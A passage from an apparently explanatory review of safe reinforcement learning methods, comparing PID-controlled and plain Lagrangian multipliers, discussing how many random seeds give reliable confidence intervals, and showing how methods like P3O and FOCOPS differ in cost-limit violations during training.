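| Soft actor-critic | Keswani and colleagues | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TD3 | Keswani and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| PPO | Tomilin and colleagues | 23 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

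Sootla and colleagues likewise found no significant difference with TRPO, even after a lot of tuning. These results give little reason to expect PID control to produce a safer final policy. Its benefit is clearer during training. On every easy CRAX task where either version broke the limit, the PID version exceeded it by less.

### How many seeds are enough

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks to find out how quickly results become reliable as seeds are added. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. With three seeds, two methods that scored 100 and 130 would typically have intervals of 60 to 140 and 78 to 182, which are too wide to tell which method is better.

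Even a narrow interval can be misleading. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

A single bad run can also dominate an average. On one half-cheetah task, Rao and colleagues report a cost of 153 for PPO with a multiplier, with a standard deviation of 341 across five seeds. One run with a cost of about 760 and four with costs near 0 would give almost exactly those numbers. The method probably works in most runs and occasionally fails badly, though the average makes it look generally unsafe.

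Slow simulators are one reason for small samples. *COP-Q* (2026), which compares methods based on soft actor-critic, uses six seeds for its navigation tasks because training takes long. CRAX simulates on a graphics card, and its full set of experiments took two weeks. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same number of steps in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

### Violations during training

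Ranking policies after training can hide large differences in how many violations occurred during training. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of their methods exceeded the cost limit during training on the easiest tasks. P3O, which most often earned the highest reward among safe policies, learned fastest on average but had the largest excess on seven of the eight tasks. On a task where a humanoid had to stay under a speed limit, P3O's cost exceeded the cost limit by an average of more than 100% across training.

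The plain multiplier and the PID version also exceeded the limit on that task during training, although all four methods satisfied it by the end. An engineer training in a simulator might reasonably choose P3O for its final reward. If the humanoid had to learn on hardware, FOCOPS would be safer because it stayed within the limit throughout, although it barely learned to move.
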